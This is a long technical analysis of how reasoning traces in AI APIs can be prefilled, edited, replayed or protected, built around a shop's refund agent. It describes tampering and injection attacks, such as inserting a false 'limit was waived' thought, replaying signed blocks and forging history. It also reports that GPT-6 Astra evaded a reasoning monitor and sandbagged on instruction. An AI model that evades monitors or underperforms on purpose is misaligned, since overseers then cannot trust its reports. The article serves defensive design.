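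Moonshot AI calls its version of prefill "Partial Mode". It recommends the feature for finishing long replies that were cut off, for role play, and for fixed openings, such as "Dear customer, hello" at the start of a customer service bot's every sentence.

In Moonshot AI's code for K3, a user asks for the full text of the *Chu Shi Biao*, a classical Chinese memorial to an emperor. The caller sends the unfinished recitation back as the start of the answer, with the model's reasoning in a separate field. According to a comment in the code, thinking mode requires that field.

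The model in this example continues the answer, not the reasoning. Moonshot doesn't show how to leave the reasoning open, but a caller might be able to replace it. The shop could write "The machine cost 180 dollars and the limit is 50, so a colleague has to decide" and let the agent write only the reply. This would make the decision predictable, but the shop's software would have to produce all the reasoning, and the agent couldn't catch a mistake before starting to answer.

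Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, has a similar rule in its guide to GLM-4.7, one of its older models. Callers must return the reasoning along with tool results. If they choose to keep reasoning across turns, they must return it unedited and in its original order. According to Zhipu, changing it leads to worse results and fewer cache hits. Cache hits save money because the provider can reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of a conversation. Zhipu doesn't say that the API will reject edited reasoning.

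The electronics company Xiaomi requires callers to return its MiMo model's reasoning after tool calls. Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* says the API returns an error if the field is missing, because the model would otherwise have an incomplete context. Like Google's check on Gemini 3, this check catches programs that lose the reasoning. But Google gives callers an encrypted string, while the companies in this section give them readable text, which callers can much more easily replace with a sentence of their own.

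### How serving software continues a message

Companies that host open-weight models often run them with existing software. One popular choice is vLLM, an open-source program with an interface much like OpenAI's API. Like Hugging Face's software, vLLM can leave the last message open for the model to continue if the caller sets `add_generation_prompt` to false and `continue_final_message` to true.

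Both settings are part of the request. An answer in the forum thread *How to pass add_generation_prompt=False from client?* tells a developer to put `add_generation_prompt` at the top level of the request body. A host that forwards every field to vLLM therefore lets its callers prefill answers, perhaps unintentionally.

Prefilling the reasoning this way is easiest when a model's format has one marker before the reasoning and one after it. In gpt-oss, the reasoning is a separate message with its own header, so the server has to handle it specially. A caller can avoid relying on that handling by using vLLM's plain completions endpoint, which accepts the whole sequence as text and doesn't apply a template. The caller then writes every marker and has almost as much control as the person running the server over what the model reads.

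According to an automated answer in the forum thread *can we preserve reasoning state across turns for multi-turn conversations for gpt-oss*, vLLM also keeps gpt-oss's reasoning from earlier turns if the caller sends it back in a separate field, but its developers first had to fix a bug in how vLLM dropped analysis messages. On a server without that fix, the shop could edit its agent's reasoning correctly and still see no effect.

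vLLM can also write at the end of the reasoning while the model is still working. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* describes a thinking budget, which limits how many tokens a model may spend on reasoning. When the model reaches the limit, vLLM inserts the marker that closes the reasoning, and the host can have it insert a sentence first. The suggested sentence has the model remark that it has to give its solution now. The model didn't choose those words, but they become the last thought before its answer.

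vLLM offers the extra sentence to make the ending more natural, but the shop could use it for guidance. If the sentence were "Refunds over 50 dollars go to staff", even a trace that ran out of budget would end with the rule. A trace that ended on its own wouldn't include the sentence, so the shop couldn't rely on it for every refund.

Text in the reasoning can't directly trigger a tool call in vLLM, which looks for tool calls only in the model's visible output. If an attacker writes a finished refund call into the reasoning, vLLM won't pass it to the shop's software, so the attacker still has to get the model to make the call in its visible output.

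### How gateways carry reasoning

Gateways to several companies' models, such as OpenRouter, have to carry both readable and encrypted reasoning. Field names have also caused confusion. OpenAI found that services hosting open models used either `reasoning` or `reasoning_content`, and recommended `reasoning`. vLLM has since switched to `reasoning`, while Google Cloud's *Thinking for open models* still uses `reasoning_content` for gpt-oss. A program that sends the wrong name may lose the reasoning without getting an error.

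OpenRouter accepts both names for plain text, according to its *Reasoning Tokens*. For models that return more than a string, a third field, `reasoning_details`, holds a list of items, each of which may contain a summary, encrypted data, or raw text with an optional signature. In some of OpenRouter's examples, the signature on the raw text is empty.

OpenRouter tells callers to return these reasoning items unmodified and in their original order. Anthropic can enforce this rule for Claude because Claude's signatures pass through the gateway. An unsigned text item, however, doesn't show whether the caller has changed it. OpenRouter could compare the item with a stored copy, but it doesn't describe doing so. So when a caller writes into a model's reasoning through a gateway, the main limit is whatever checks the company running the model makes.

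One of OpenRouter's examples takes a reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1 and gives it to a small OpenAI model by putting it in the user's message, as "context to help you". This works with any provider. OpenRouter describes it as injecting one model's reasoning into another, which could mislead a reader, because the OpenAI model treats the trace as user text and the caller gains no write access to the model's reasoning.

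### The host decides

A developer's API rules don't come with a downloaded model. Moonshot tells callers to return Kimi K3's reasoning, but NVIDIA's *Request response from the model* lists the reasoning field as optional on its hosted version. FriendliAI's *Control Reasoning* gives a default for GLM-5.2 that clears old thinking. Permissions don't transfer automatically either. In *Partial Mode Support*, on K3's download page, bibibi12345 pointed out that Moonshot's official API supports prefill and asked about support in the open release.

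A host can also forbid things the weights allow. By default, vLLM ignores any chat template a caller sends and uses the server's own, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. Without this default, a caller could send a template that puts "the limit was waived" at the start of the reasoning in every turn.

Other defaults are more permissive. vLLM lets a request override the server's setting for whether a model thinks. If the shop turns thinking on for everyone but its website forwards whatever fields the browser sends, a customer could turn thinking off, and the agent would decide on the refund without reasoning first.

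Alibaba Cloud has a stricter rule, allowing prefill for Qwen3-Max only when thinking is off, much as Anthropic did for its models in 2025. Alibaba hasn't published the weights of Qwen3-Max, but a company hosting an open-weight model could adopt the same rule by rejecting prefill requests with thinking on before they reach vLLM.

A shop that runs gpt-oss itself has to make these decisions. It should accept only the customer's words from the browser, build the rest of the request on its server, and keep the plain completions endpoint private. It can also add a tag that covers the reasoning and the messages before it, to detect changes by an attacker who gets into the database, as long as it keeps the key elsewhere. The shop can still write "check the limit first" into the reasoning and compute a new tag, and so can an attacker who takes over the server and gets the key.

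These rules apply only to people who reach the model through that host. That is enough to protect a shop's refunds, because a customer who runs a private copy of gpt-oss and gets it to treat the refund limit as waived still can't get the shop's money. But someone who wants help with a break-in needs only the model's text. If one host won't let them write into the reasoning, they can look for another that will, or download the weights and run the model themselves if they can afford the hardware.

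## What operators can still do to guide reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't document any way for the shop to write into its agent's reasoning, so the shop has to guide the agent with instructions. If instructions work as well as a sentence written into its reasoning, the restriction hinders attackers without hurting honest operators. If they work less well, the agent will make mistakes that the sentence could have prevented, such as a 180-dollar refund for a coffee machine.

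### Adding a sentence to the trace

The most direct evidence comes from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (March 2025), which compared reminders in the prompt with sentences inserted into the trace. The researchers used four open-weight models: QwQ-32B and three models distilled from DeepSeek R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Their method needs software that monitors the trace as the model writes it. When the trace ends with a chosen string, the software adds a sentence and the model continues from there. The string can be the marker that opens the reasoning, the marker that closes it, or a word like "wait". The researchers mostly used the opening marker because early insertions worked best, so most of their experiments amounted to prefilling the reasoning.

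The first test, IFEval, has 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing an itinerary without commas. Another model restated each instruction as a reminder to add to the prompt. The researchers then turned each reminder into a first-person sentence to insert into the reasoning trace, such as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas". The inserted sentence raised accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points over the plain prompt, depending on the model. For the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, accuracy was only 1.9 points higher with the inserted sentence than with the reminder in the prompt.

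The second test, SEP, is closer to the shop's problem with text from strangers. It hides an unrelated command in the material the model is working on and counts how often the model ignores it. These are the percentages of hidden commands that each model ignored:

| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder in the prompt | Sentence in the trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
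| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 43.4 |

The reminder and the inserted sentence worked about equally well on their own, averaging 44.6% and 45.2%. The sentence did better on two models, the reminder on QwQ-32B, and they tied on the fourth. Using both beat using either one on every model, by as much as 20 points over the reminder alone. An operator who can only write instructions can't get this gain.

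Some of the gain may come from repetition, because the combined version states the rule one more time. The main results don't include a prompt with two reminders, which would have shown the effect of repetition alone.

The largest effects were on safety. XSTest contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. With a plain prompt, the R1 models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. When the researchers started the reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant", refusals rose by more than 40 percentage points. The two larger R1 models still answered nearly all the harmless requests. In the 32-billion-parameter model, combining the sentence with a safety reminder raised refusals by about 30 points over the reminder alone.

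However, these models had a lot of room to improve. OpenAI's o3-mini refused nearly all the harmful requests without an inserted sentence, so adding one could hardly have made it safer on this test. A separate filter may have contributed to its refusals.

The researchers explain their results with attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives each earlier token as it writes. While reasoning, the models attended mostly to the trace and much less to the prompt. This would explain why adding a sentence to the trace has a further effect even when the prompt already contains it, though attention is only a rough guide to what influences a model.

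Later work on refusals complicates this explanation. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reports that refusals by newer open-weight models, including gpt-oss, could be predicted with a balanced accuracy of about 88% before the model had written any visible reasoning. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the trace. This fits the finding that early insertions work best, and it suggests that the prompt has already had much of its effect by the time the reasoning starts, which is good news for operators who can only write prompts. A refund decision may be different, because it depends on a price that the agent has to look up first.

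Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2025 comparison on the models the shop would choose from today. Outsiders can't run it on Claude or GPT-6 because it requires write access that the providers withhold. The gains from inserted sentences may well be smaller on models that follow instructions better. QwQ-32B gained the least from them on IFEval and was the only model to do better with the reminder on SEP, but one model is weak evidence of a trend.

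### Getting an instruction to the model in time

Instructions can replace write access only if they reach the model when it needs them. A system prompt comes at the start of the conversation, and an agent that has made dozens of tool calls since then may no longer give it much weight.

Anthropic's solution is the mid-conversation system message, which it introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The operator adds a message with the role "system" at the point where an instruction should start to apply. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, the message has the operator's authority, so it takes precedence if the user asks for something different. It also overrides earlier system messages and the original system prompt.

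The shop can therefore put "Compare the price with the 50-dollar refund limit before deciding" in a system message directly after the order lookup result, so the agent reads it just before it starts to reason. A reasoning prefill would put the sentence only slightly later, after the markers that open the model's turn. The main difference is that the agent reads the system message as an instruction from the shop, while it would read the prefill as its own thought.

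Anthropic allows these messages after a user's message or a tool result, but not between a tool call and its result. It also advises operators to state facts instead of giving commands that override the user, because it trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user. "The machine cost 180 dollars, and refunds over 50 need a colleague's approval" should work better than "Ignore the customer's request for a refund".

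The shop's reminder may be less reliable on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic trained these models to resist malicious instructions in tool results, and as a side effect they may treat a system message directly after a tool result as untrusted text and ignore it. If the user types something while the agent is working, Anthropic recommends putting that text in the user's message instead. It still recommends separate system messages for reminders, so the shop would have to test whether its reminder works directly after a tool result.

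A reminder after every tool result would soon fill the conversation with copies. To prevent this, the operator can make a system message turn-scoped by setting its `clear_at` field to `next_user_message`. The model receives the message only until the next message with the user's role, which may be another tool result. After that, the text stays in the operator's records, but the operator no longer pays for it. The operator has to keep sending the old copies unchanged, because deleting one would invalidate the reasoning that came after it.

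One of Anthropic's examples of a turn-scoped message guides Claude's reasoning by telling it to first "privately list what you need next" and then request all the independent items at once. A system message can also change the effort setting, which controls how deeply the model thinks. The shop could raise it for the refund decision and lower it when the customer asks about delivery times.

OpenAI's equivalent is the developer message. An experiment in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how strongly such a message can affect a model's reasoning. OpenAI's researchers told Astra to attack a decoy storage server, and a monitor that could see only the reasoning caught every successful attack. They then added a developer message saying that such a monitor was watching. The message didn't ask Astra to hide anything, but Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed more of the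 attacks. For some successful attacks at the highest effort settings, Astra wrote no reasoning at all. OpenAI ran the experiment to study evasion, but the result also answers the shop's question.

### Wording and conclusions

The model also has to act on the instruction while it reasons. OpenAI's CoT-Control measures only part of this. Each task combines a question from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

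When OpenAI published the test in March 2026, 13 reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models generally understood the instructions, and many wrote in the trace that they were breaking them but continued to do so. Larger models did somewhat better, but scores fell as models reasoned for longer, and further training cut one small model's score by more than 90%. OpenAI also used software to search for prompts that would make models comply. These prompts helped with the instructions used in the search but helped little with new kinds of instructions.

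GPT-6 Astra's later score of 60.9% is an improvement, but for an operator who needs exact words in the reasoning, asking for them is still much less reliable than prefill, which inserts them every time.

The shop, though, needs the agent to compare 180 dollars with the limit and reach the right decision, whatever words it uses. CoT-Control doesn't measure that. Two of OpenAI's results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, show that control over wording and control over conclusions can differ.

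In one task, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It followed the instruction, filling its trace with a calm scene of sunlight on a wooden desk, and still answered correctly.

OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor reading the reasoning trace still caught almost all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. So Sol could underperform when told to, even though it couldn't keep the plan out of its reasoning.

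According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 scored even lower than Sol on CoT-Control, but its trace often contained long discussions of the instruction, including whether to obey it. The instruction clearly affected the content of the reasoning, even though the model didn't change its wording.

Models follow instructions about the task, such as "Check the limit first", far more readily than a ban on capital letters. Both the low CoT-Control scores and Astra's high one are therefore weak evidence about whether operators can rely on instructions. The 2025 comparison is more relevant because it tested whether the model did the task properly. Its results suggest that a good reminder provides much of the benefit of an inserted sentence, and a current model probably needs the sentence less.

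However, instructions can't fully replace writing into the model's reasoning. If the shop ran its own model, it could stop the agent halfway through a mistaken thought and correct it. In the 2025 study, a second model similarly revised the trace as the first one reasoned. This sometimes worked better than handwritten sentences, although it needed more computing power. On a closed API, once the agent starts reasoning, the shop can't add anything until the agent calls a tool or answers.

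### The refund reminder on each API

The shop has different options for its reminder on each API, and different ways to check what happened:

| Where the agent runs | Where the reminder can go | What the shop can look at afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A developer message after the order lookup | A summary, the number of reasoning tokens, the tool call |
| Anthropic | A turn-scoped system message after the order lookup | A summary, the tool call |
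| Google | The agent's standing instructions, or text next to the lookup's result | A summary if there is one, the function call |
| DeepSeek's own API | The instructions, or the reasoning itself through prefill | The full trace, the tool call |
| The shop's own server | Anywhere, including the middle of the reasoning | The full trace, the tool call |

On OpenAI's newest models, the shop should add the reminder to the end of the conversation and leave earlier messages unchanged, because the API removes reasoning that comes after a rewritten part of the conversation.

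Under Google's rules, a message with ordinary text starts a new turn. If the shop adds its reminder as text next to the order's price, the API may therefore treat the lookup as part of an earlier turn and stop checking its signature. Google doesn't discuss this case. The shop can avoid the problem by putting the reminder in the standing instructions, though the agent would then read it much earlier.

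On any of these APIs, a short reminder is probably best. In the 2025 study, a longer safety text made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. An agent that reads three paragraphs about refund fraud may start referring 20-dollar refund requests to staff.

The three closed providers give the shop at most a summary of the trace, so the shop can't confirm that the agent made the comparison. Even the full trace would leave some doubt, because a model can reach an answer without writing down how, as the example of Astra's wooden desk shows.

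The shop can still measure whether the reminder works. It could write several hundred test conversations with broken products at various prices, run them with and without the reminder, and count the refunds over 50 dollars. This works with every provider and doesn't require the trace. But if the agent is already right 99% of the time, 200 conversations will contain only about two mistakes, which is too few to show an improvement, so the shop would need thousands of conversations.

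### Taking the tool away

The shop could build a rule as simple as a refund limit into the refund tool instead of relying on the agent's reasoning. On Claude, the shop can also control when the agent has the tool, because Anthropic lets operators offer and withdraw tools during a conversation.

The operator lists every tool at the start and marks any that the model shouldn't have yet. A system message can later offer one of these tools with a `tool_addition` block or withdraw a tool with a `tool_removal` block. When the order lookup returns a price of $180, the shop's software could withdraw the refund tool and add a note that a colleague will decide. Or the shop could withhold the tool at first and offer it only if the price is below the limit.

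A newer beta feature lets the operator define a tool or replace its definition mid-conversation. The shop could use this to offer a refund tool whose description gives the current limit, without changing the original tool list, which would invalidate the agent's reasoning. Tool changes can't be limited to one turn, so a withdrawn tool stays withdrawn until the shop offers it again.

This only works if the shop's software can apply the rule. Software can compare two prices, but it may not be able to tell whether the customer's photo shows a broken coffee machine. For that decision the shop needs the agent's judgement, which it has to guide with instructions.

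### Lost reasoning

Developers often guide an agent by rewriting the conversation between requests. They might update the time in the system prompt, add a reminder and delete it afterwards, or shorten old messages. On Claude models that check the earlier conversation, each of these changes can cost the agent its reasoning. Anthropic suggests a replacement for each one:

| What the developer's software does | Anthropic's replacement |
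|---|---|
| Rewrites the system prompt when the time, mode or budget changes | A fixed system prompt, with changes in later system messages |
| Adds a reminder and deletes it on the next request | A turn-scoped system message that stays in the records |
| Adds or removes tools | A fixed list of tools, with system messages that offer or withdraw them |
| Summarises old turns | Compaction on Anthropic's server, which can follow the developer's own summary instructions |
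| Deletes old tool results or old reasoning | Context editing on Anthropic's server |
| Deletes a turn from the middle to change an instruction | A new system message |
| Links to an image that keeps changing | An uploaded file, or the image data itself |
| Rebuilds the model's reply from its parts | The stored reply, sent back exactly as it arrived |

Several of these features were still in beta when Anthropic published the list in September 2026. Mid-conversation system messages were already stable.

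Compaction means replacing a long conversation with a summary before it exceeds the model's limit. A developer can still do this without Anthropic's server by summarizing everything so far and starting again from the summary. The API has no old reasoning to check, so the request succeeds. Anthropic says it trains Claude on long tasks with this method, which works about as well as more elaborate ones for most purposes.

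A developer who summarises the old turns but keeps the recent ones word for word has to remove the reasoning from the recent turns or let the API drop it. The model wrote that reasoning when the full conversation was still there, so it no longer matches what comes before it. The same applies when a program writes the summary in the background while the conversation continues, because any reasoning written before the summary replaces the old turns won't match either. Anthropic also warns developers not to summarise while a tool call is unfinished, because the model needs its reasoning to finish the step.

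If the shop's own software writes the summary, it can use only the text it can read. If the agent had begun to suspect a scam but hadn't yet mentioned it to the customer, the suspicion would be in the encrypted reasoning, which the software can't read, so the summary would leave it out.

The API can report to developers what the server removed in context editing and any reasoning it dropped. In Anthropic's example of context editing, the server cleared eight tool uses and 50,000 tokens.

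Anthropic offers no way to carry reasoning over when an operator switches models. Whenever the shop moves a conversation from Fable 5.2 down to Opus 5.5, Opus has to work from the visible messages alone.

These burdens fall mainly on developers of long-running agents, who have the most reason to edit their conversations and the most reasoning to lose. A simple chat product that only adds messages to the end of the conversation doesn't have to change anything. Leaving the earlier conversation unedited also saves money, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for the part it can read from its cache.

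### Faults outside the operator's control

An operator can follow all of Anthropic's advice and still lose reasoning or money because of software between its product and the model. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes a July 2026 case involving LiteLLM's gateway software. Some older Claude models rejected mid-conversation system messages, so LiteLLM began moving all such messages into the main system prompt for one of Amazon's interfaces. This stopped the errors, but every new system message now changed the start of the conversation.

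As a result, Amazon could reuse much less of its earlier computation. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of input read from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. The model's answers were still correct, so customers could notice the fault only in their usage figures and bills. LiteLLM fixed the fault within a week of release.

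The incident happened before Anthropic introduced its conversation check. On a model with the check, the same change would alter the system prompt and could also invalidate the agent's earlier reasoning. A developer who had used system messages to avoid this would still get the error.

Gateways also make the check harder to predict. OpenRouter says that only some providers apply the check to Fable 5.1, and that the others may start enforcing it. It passes errors on to the developer and drops the mismatched reasoning only if the developer asks. An agent that edits its history might therefore work in testing and fail later with no change to its code.

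The signature errors of January 2026 affected even developers who had sent the reasoning back exactly as they received it. Anthropic warned of leftover errors involving responses from midnight to 08:00 UTC. A company that kept a second platform as a backup would have had the most trouble, because the backup might have rejected conversations already under way.

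## What an attacker can still change

The checks that make work harder for honest developers also restrict attackers, but many attackers don't need to change the agent's reasoning. A customer using the shop's chat window can only write messages, while someone who has broken into the shop's database can change everything stored there, including the agent's reasoning, visible replies and tool results.

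### Five attackers

The table below shows whether each attacker can start new reasoning, edit earlier reasoning or insert reasoning from elsewhere. An API with no check accepts any reasoning text the caller sends, as DeepSeek's appears to do. An API with a genuineness check accepts only reasoning that the provider's own model wrote. "Binding" means a conversation check like the one on Claude Fable 5.2. The table assumes that an API with a genuineness check also stops callers from starting the reasoning, as Anthropic's does.

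| Attacker | No check | Genuineness check | Genuineness check and binding | Where "the limit was waived" can still go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer in the shop's chat | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The customer's own message |
| Author of a web page the agent reads | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The page |
| Someone who can alter the shop's stored conversations | Edit or insert reasoning | Replay genuine reasoning | Nothing | A tool result or the agent's visible replies |
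| Dishonest API customer | Insert or edit reasoning, and start it if the API allows prefill | Replay genuine reasoning | Nothing | Instructions, messages and tool results |
| Person running an open-weight model | Start, edit or insert reasoning | The same | The same | The reasoning itself |

The checks don't change what the customer or the author of the web page can do, because neither ever had write access to the reasoning. But if the shop's website lets the browser supply the conversation history, the customer can do everything in the third row.

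The checks matter most against the attacker with database access. With no check, they can replace the agent's note about the 50-dollar limit with "the limit was waived". With a genuineness check, they need a real block in which a model accepted a waiver, such as the one from last week. Because the blocks are encrypted, they have to guess from the visible messages which block that is. They might also produce one on their own account, since *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* found in tests that genuine blocks worked on other accounts. With binding, both blocks fail. An account check alone would stop the attacker's own block but not last week's, because last week's conversation and the current one both belong to the shop's account.

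A dishonest API customer is more likely to want the model to believe that they are an authorised security tester than to want a refund limit waived, since the limit would be their own. Binding keeps the false claim out of the reasoning, but the customer can still put it in the system prompt, which API customers are allowed to write.

Whoever runs an open-weight model can switch off any check, so the three columns are the same.

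"Nothing" in the binding column refers only to writing, so the database attacker can still delete all of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's check, as the company describes it, also doesn't verify that a conversation is complete. If an attacker restored an earlier, shorter version of the conversation, every block would still match the messages before it.

### Whether the model would notice

If a model could recognise that someone had changed its reasoning, the API would have less need to check. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers altered half of each model's reasoning traces on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They then gave the model its traces, warned it that someone might have changed its reasoning,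 and asked whether this had happened. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The models generally did only slightly better than guessing. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of a trace, most results on the science and general knowledge questions weren't significantly better than guessing. The models did no better when they had to report a change while still reasoning. Without the warning, they performed at chance in early experiments.

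In another test, the researchers told the models that one step had been changed and what kind of change it was, then asked them to find it. On the general knowledge questions, the models found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. They located a missing or paraphrased step in only a few percent of cases.

The false waiver is harder to spot than an irrelevant step because it fits a conversation about refunds. When Napa and colleagues inserted a step that was on topic but didn't follow from the earlier reasoning, detection fell well below 50%. But they also cite informal 2025 experiments by Cywiński and colleagues, in which models were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. The waiver does both, so the shop's agent might question it.

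The models were also as good at detecting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. They seem to notice that the text is odd, without recognising their own writing. This supports checking the reasoning outside the model, at least for these four models. A stronger model, or one trained for the task, might do better, but the researchers couldn't test the leading closed models because their APIs don't allow prefilled reasoning.

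### What the checks don't cover

A signature on a reasoning block proves where the reasoning came from, but the model may have based that reasoning on a lie. If an agent relies on a false claim on a courier's tracking page and writes "the limit was waived" in its own reasoning, the API signs that reasoning as usual and binds it to the conversation containing the false page.

Attackers can also put text that imitates a model's reasoning in a user's message or a tool result. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that models tend to treat such text as their own reasoning. The integrity checks don't apply to this text because it isn't in a reasoning block, so an attacker can get some of the benefit of write access without having it.

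Anthropic's conversation check covers tool results and web pages, but only those that come before a reasoning block. When the order lookup has just returned a price of 180 dollars, the agent hasn't reasoned about it yet, so no later block can reveal a change. If the attacker with access to the database adds a false note that a supervisor approved the full refund, the request still passes the check. Once the agent has reasoned about the note, the check covers it, and the shop can't remove the note without invalidating that reasoning.

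This helps the shop if it discovers the false note and deletes it. If the shop lets the API drop mismatched blocks, the agent also loses every reasoning block that followed the note. Without a conversation check, the agent could keep relying on the waiver after the note was gone. Even with the check, the shop would have to find any visible reply in which the agent had repeated the claim.

Some attacks bypass the model. The Python version of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, runs a tool call at the end of the supplied history without first calling the model. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns that whoever wrote the call chooses both the tool and its arguments. If the shop used this software and accepted history from the browser, a customer could add a refund call in the agent's name, and it would run before the model could consider the limit.

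### What the shop can do

The provider can't close these gaps alone, because it doesn't control the shop's website or database. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls agent security a responsibility shared by developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool providers, outside services and users. The Forum is an industry body, so it has an interest in sharing the burden, but its description is accurate here. The shop has to decide who can write each part of its conversations.

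The shop's server should keep the conversation history. The customer's browser should send only the new message, and the server should build the rest of the request. Microsoft's *Security Considerations*, a guide to connecting apps to agents, recommends this arrangement and warns developers not to let browsers or mobile apps reach the agent's server directly. It also recommends generating random conversation identifiers on the server and checking that a customer owns a conversation before loading it.

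The ownership check matters even with binding, because all the shop's customers share its API account. If one customer could open another's conversation by sending its identifier, every reasoning block in it would pass, since the conversation itself is valid. OpenAI's newest models also compare an end-user identifier, but that only helps if the shop assigns those identifiers correctly.

The server should accept only user text from customers and label all of it as user messages, whatever role the browser assigns. Microsoft warns that a malicious app could otherwise send system messages, invented assistant replies or false tool calls. It could also hide instructions in tool descriptions or other data it passes to the agent. The shop should also reject encrypted reasoning from the browser, since the shop can't read what it contains.

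Filtering a history supplied by a customer is a poor substitute for using one from a trusted source. Strands Agents offers code that removes tool calls from the end of an untrusted history, but warns that false tool results elsewhere in the history will still reach the model. It recommends building the history from the shop's own application, or from storage that only the application can write to.

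The shop should be equally careful about add-ons. Microsoft warns in the documentation for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, that add-ons which supply context or stored history can insert messages with any role, including system. A badly chosen add-on would therefore give its maker much the same access as the attacker in the database has.

Microsoft also treats genuine assistant messages as untrusted, while Strands Agents says that history from the shop's own storage is trusted. These recommendations are compatible because the shop can trust that its storage contains what the agent wrote without trusting that the agent was right.

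To detect changes to stored conversations, the shop can add its own tag to each complete transcript, as it could with gpt-oss. The tag would cover the newest tool result and reveal that someone had deleted all the reasoning, neither of which Anthropic's check can do. An old transcript would still have a valid tag, so the shop also needs to record the latest version number somewhere the attacker can't write.

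A tag doesn't help if the attacker changes the data before it enters the conversation. If the false supervisor's note is in the order system, the lookup will return it and the shop will tag it as genuine.

**Transcripts with encrypted blocks are best treated as confidential.** If the shop removes a customer's address from a transcript before sending it to a contractor who is investigating a fault, the address may still be in the agent's encrypted reasoning, where the shop can't see it. Anthropic's account check reduces this risk, but Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 don't have it.

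It is safer to remove every reasoning block before a transcript leaves the company. The contractor can't read the blocks, so they will rarely be needed. If a customer asks the shop to delete their personal data, the shop should delete the blocks because it can't search the encrypted reasoning for that data.

The agent may still believe a customer's lie despite these precautions, so the shop should also limit what a mistaken agent can do. Microsoft recommends human approval for sensitive tool calls, and the shop could require it for every refund over $50. The employee who approves the refund should see the price and any waiver in the shop's own records, because the agent's explanation may repeat the false claim. A limit built into the refund tool would apply regardless of what anyone had written in the agent's reasoning.

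### Whose interests the checks serve

Given this list, a developer might argue that the provider is using its checks to protect its own business and making customers rewrite their software to help. The shop still has to secure its website and database, and its own tag would detect more tampering than Anthropic's conversation check. Anthropic says it introduced that check to prevent distillation, which mainly threatens Anthropic.

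Mozilla.ai makes a related complaint in *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google encrypt their models' reasoning, a developer who switches providers can take the visible conclusions but not the reasoning behind them. The article cites OpenAI's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning between turns and OpenAI's server compacted long conversations, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

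The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning, because both settings changed at once. But it suggests that an agent could lose much more by restarting a long task elsewhere than OpenAI's older figure of about 3% implied. Mozilla.ai has a commercial interest here because it is building a product that lets developers manage models from several companies, but its description of the encryption is accurate.

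O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* argues that what an API lets developers do is a policy decision as well as a technical one. Open-weight models show that this is true of write access.

Customers also bear some of the cost of the wider campaign against distillation. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its safety systems block, even if the model generates no answer. This makes repeated extraction attempts more expensive, but Anthropic admits that the filters also block some legitimate requests. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic puts the false positive rate below 0.1%. If that means fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests, a company making 100,000 requests a month could have up to 100 blocked by mistake, though an ordinary shop would probably have far fewer.

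Anthropic also says it gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight distillation. That shows it takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company may sensibly give up some revenue to stop competitors from copying its main product.

A check can protect the shop whatever the check was designed for. The comparison on Anthropic's servers fails whether a misplaced thought came from a distiller or from someone trying to steal 180 dollars. The shop could build a similar check, but many shops won't. A check in the API also protects the customers of companies that have never considered the problem.

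Anthropic's default setting also helps because it returns an error on a mismatch, which a developer who never edits conversations would have good reason to investigate. A developer who has chosen to drop mismatched blocks could more easily miss the attack.

This reply justifies checking who wrote the reasoning, but not hiding the reasoning from the shop. A provider could return readable reasoning with a tag that still lets its server detect every forged or edited thought, and it could bind the text to a conversation in the same way. The shop could then see why its agent approved a refund and check a transcript for a customer's address before sharing it.

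Hiding the text makes an attacker's work harder, because someone who steals the database can't read the agent's reasoning or easily choose a block to replay. But the same database contains the customers' messages and orders in plain text, and binding would stop the replay anyway. The encryption therefore mainly benefits the provider, while the shop gets most of its protection from the tag and the binding.
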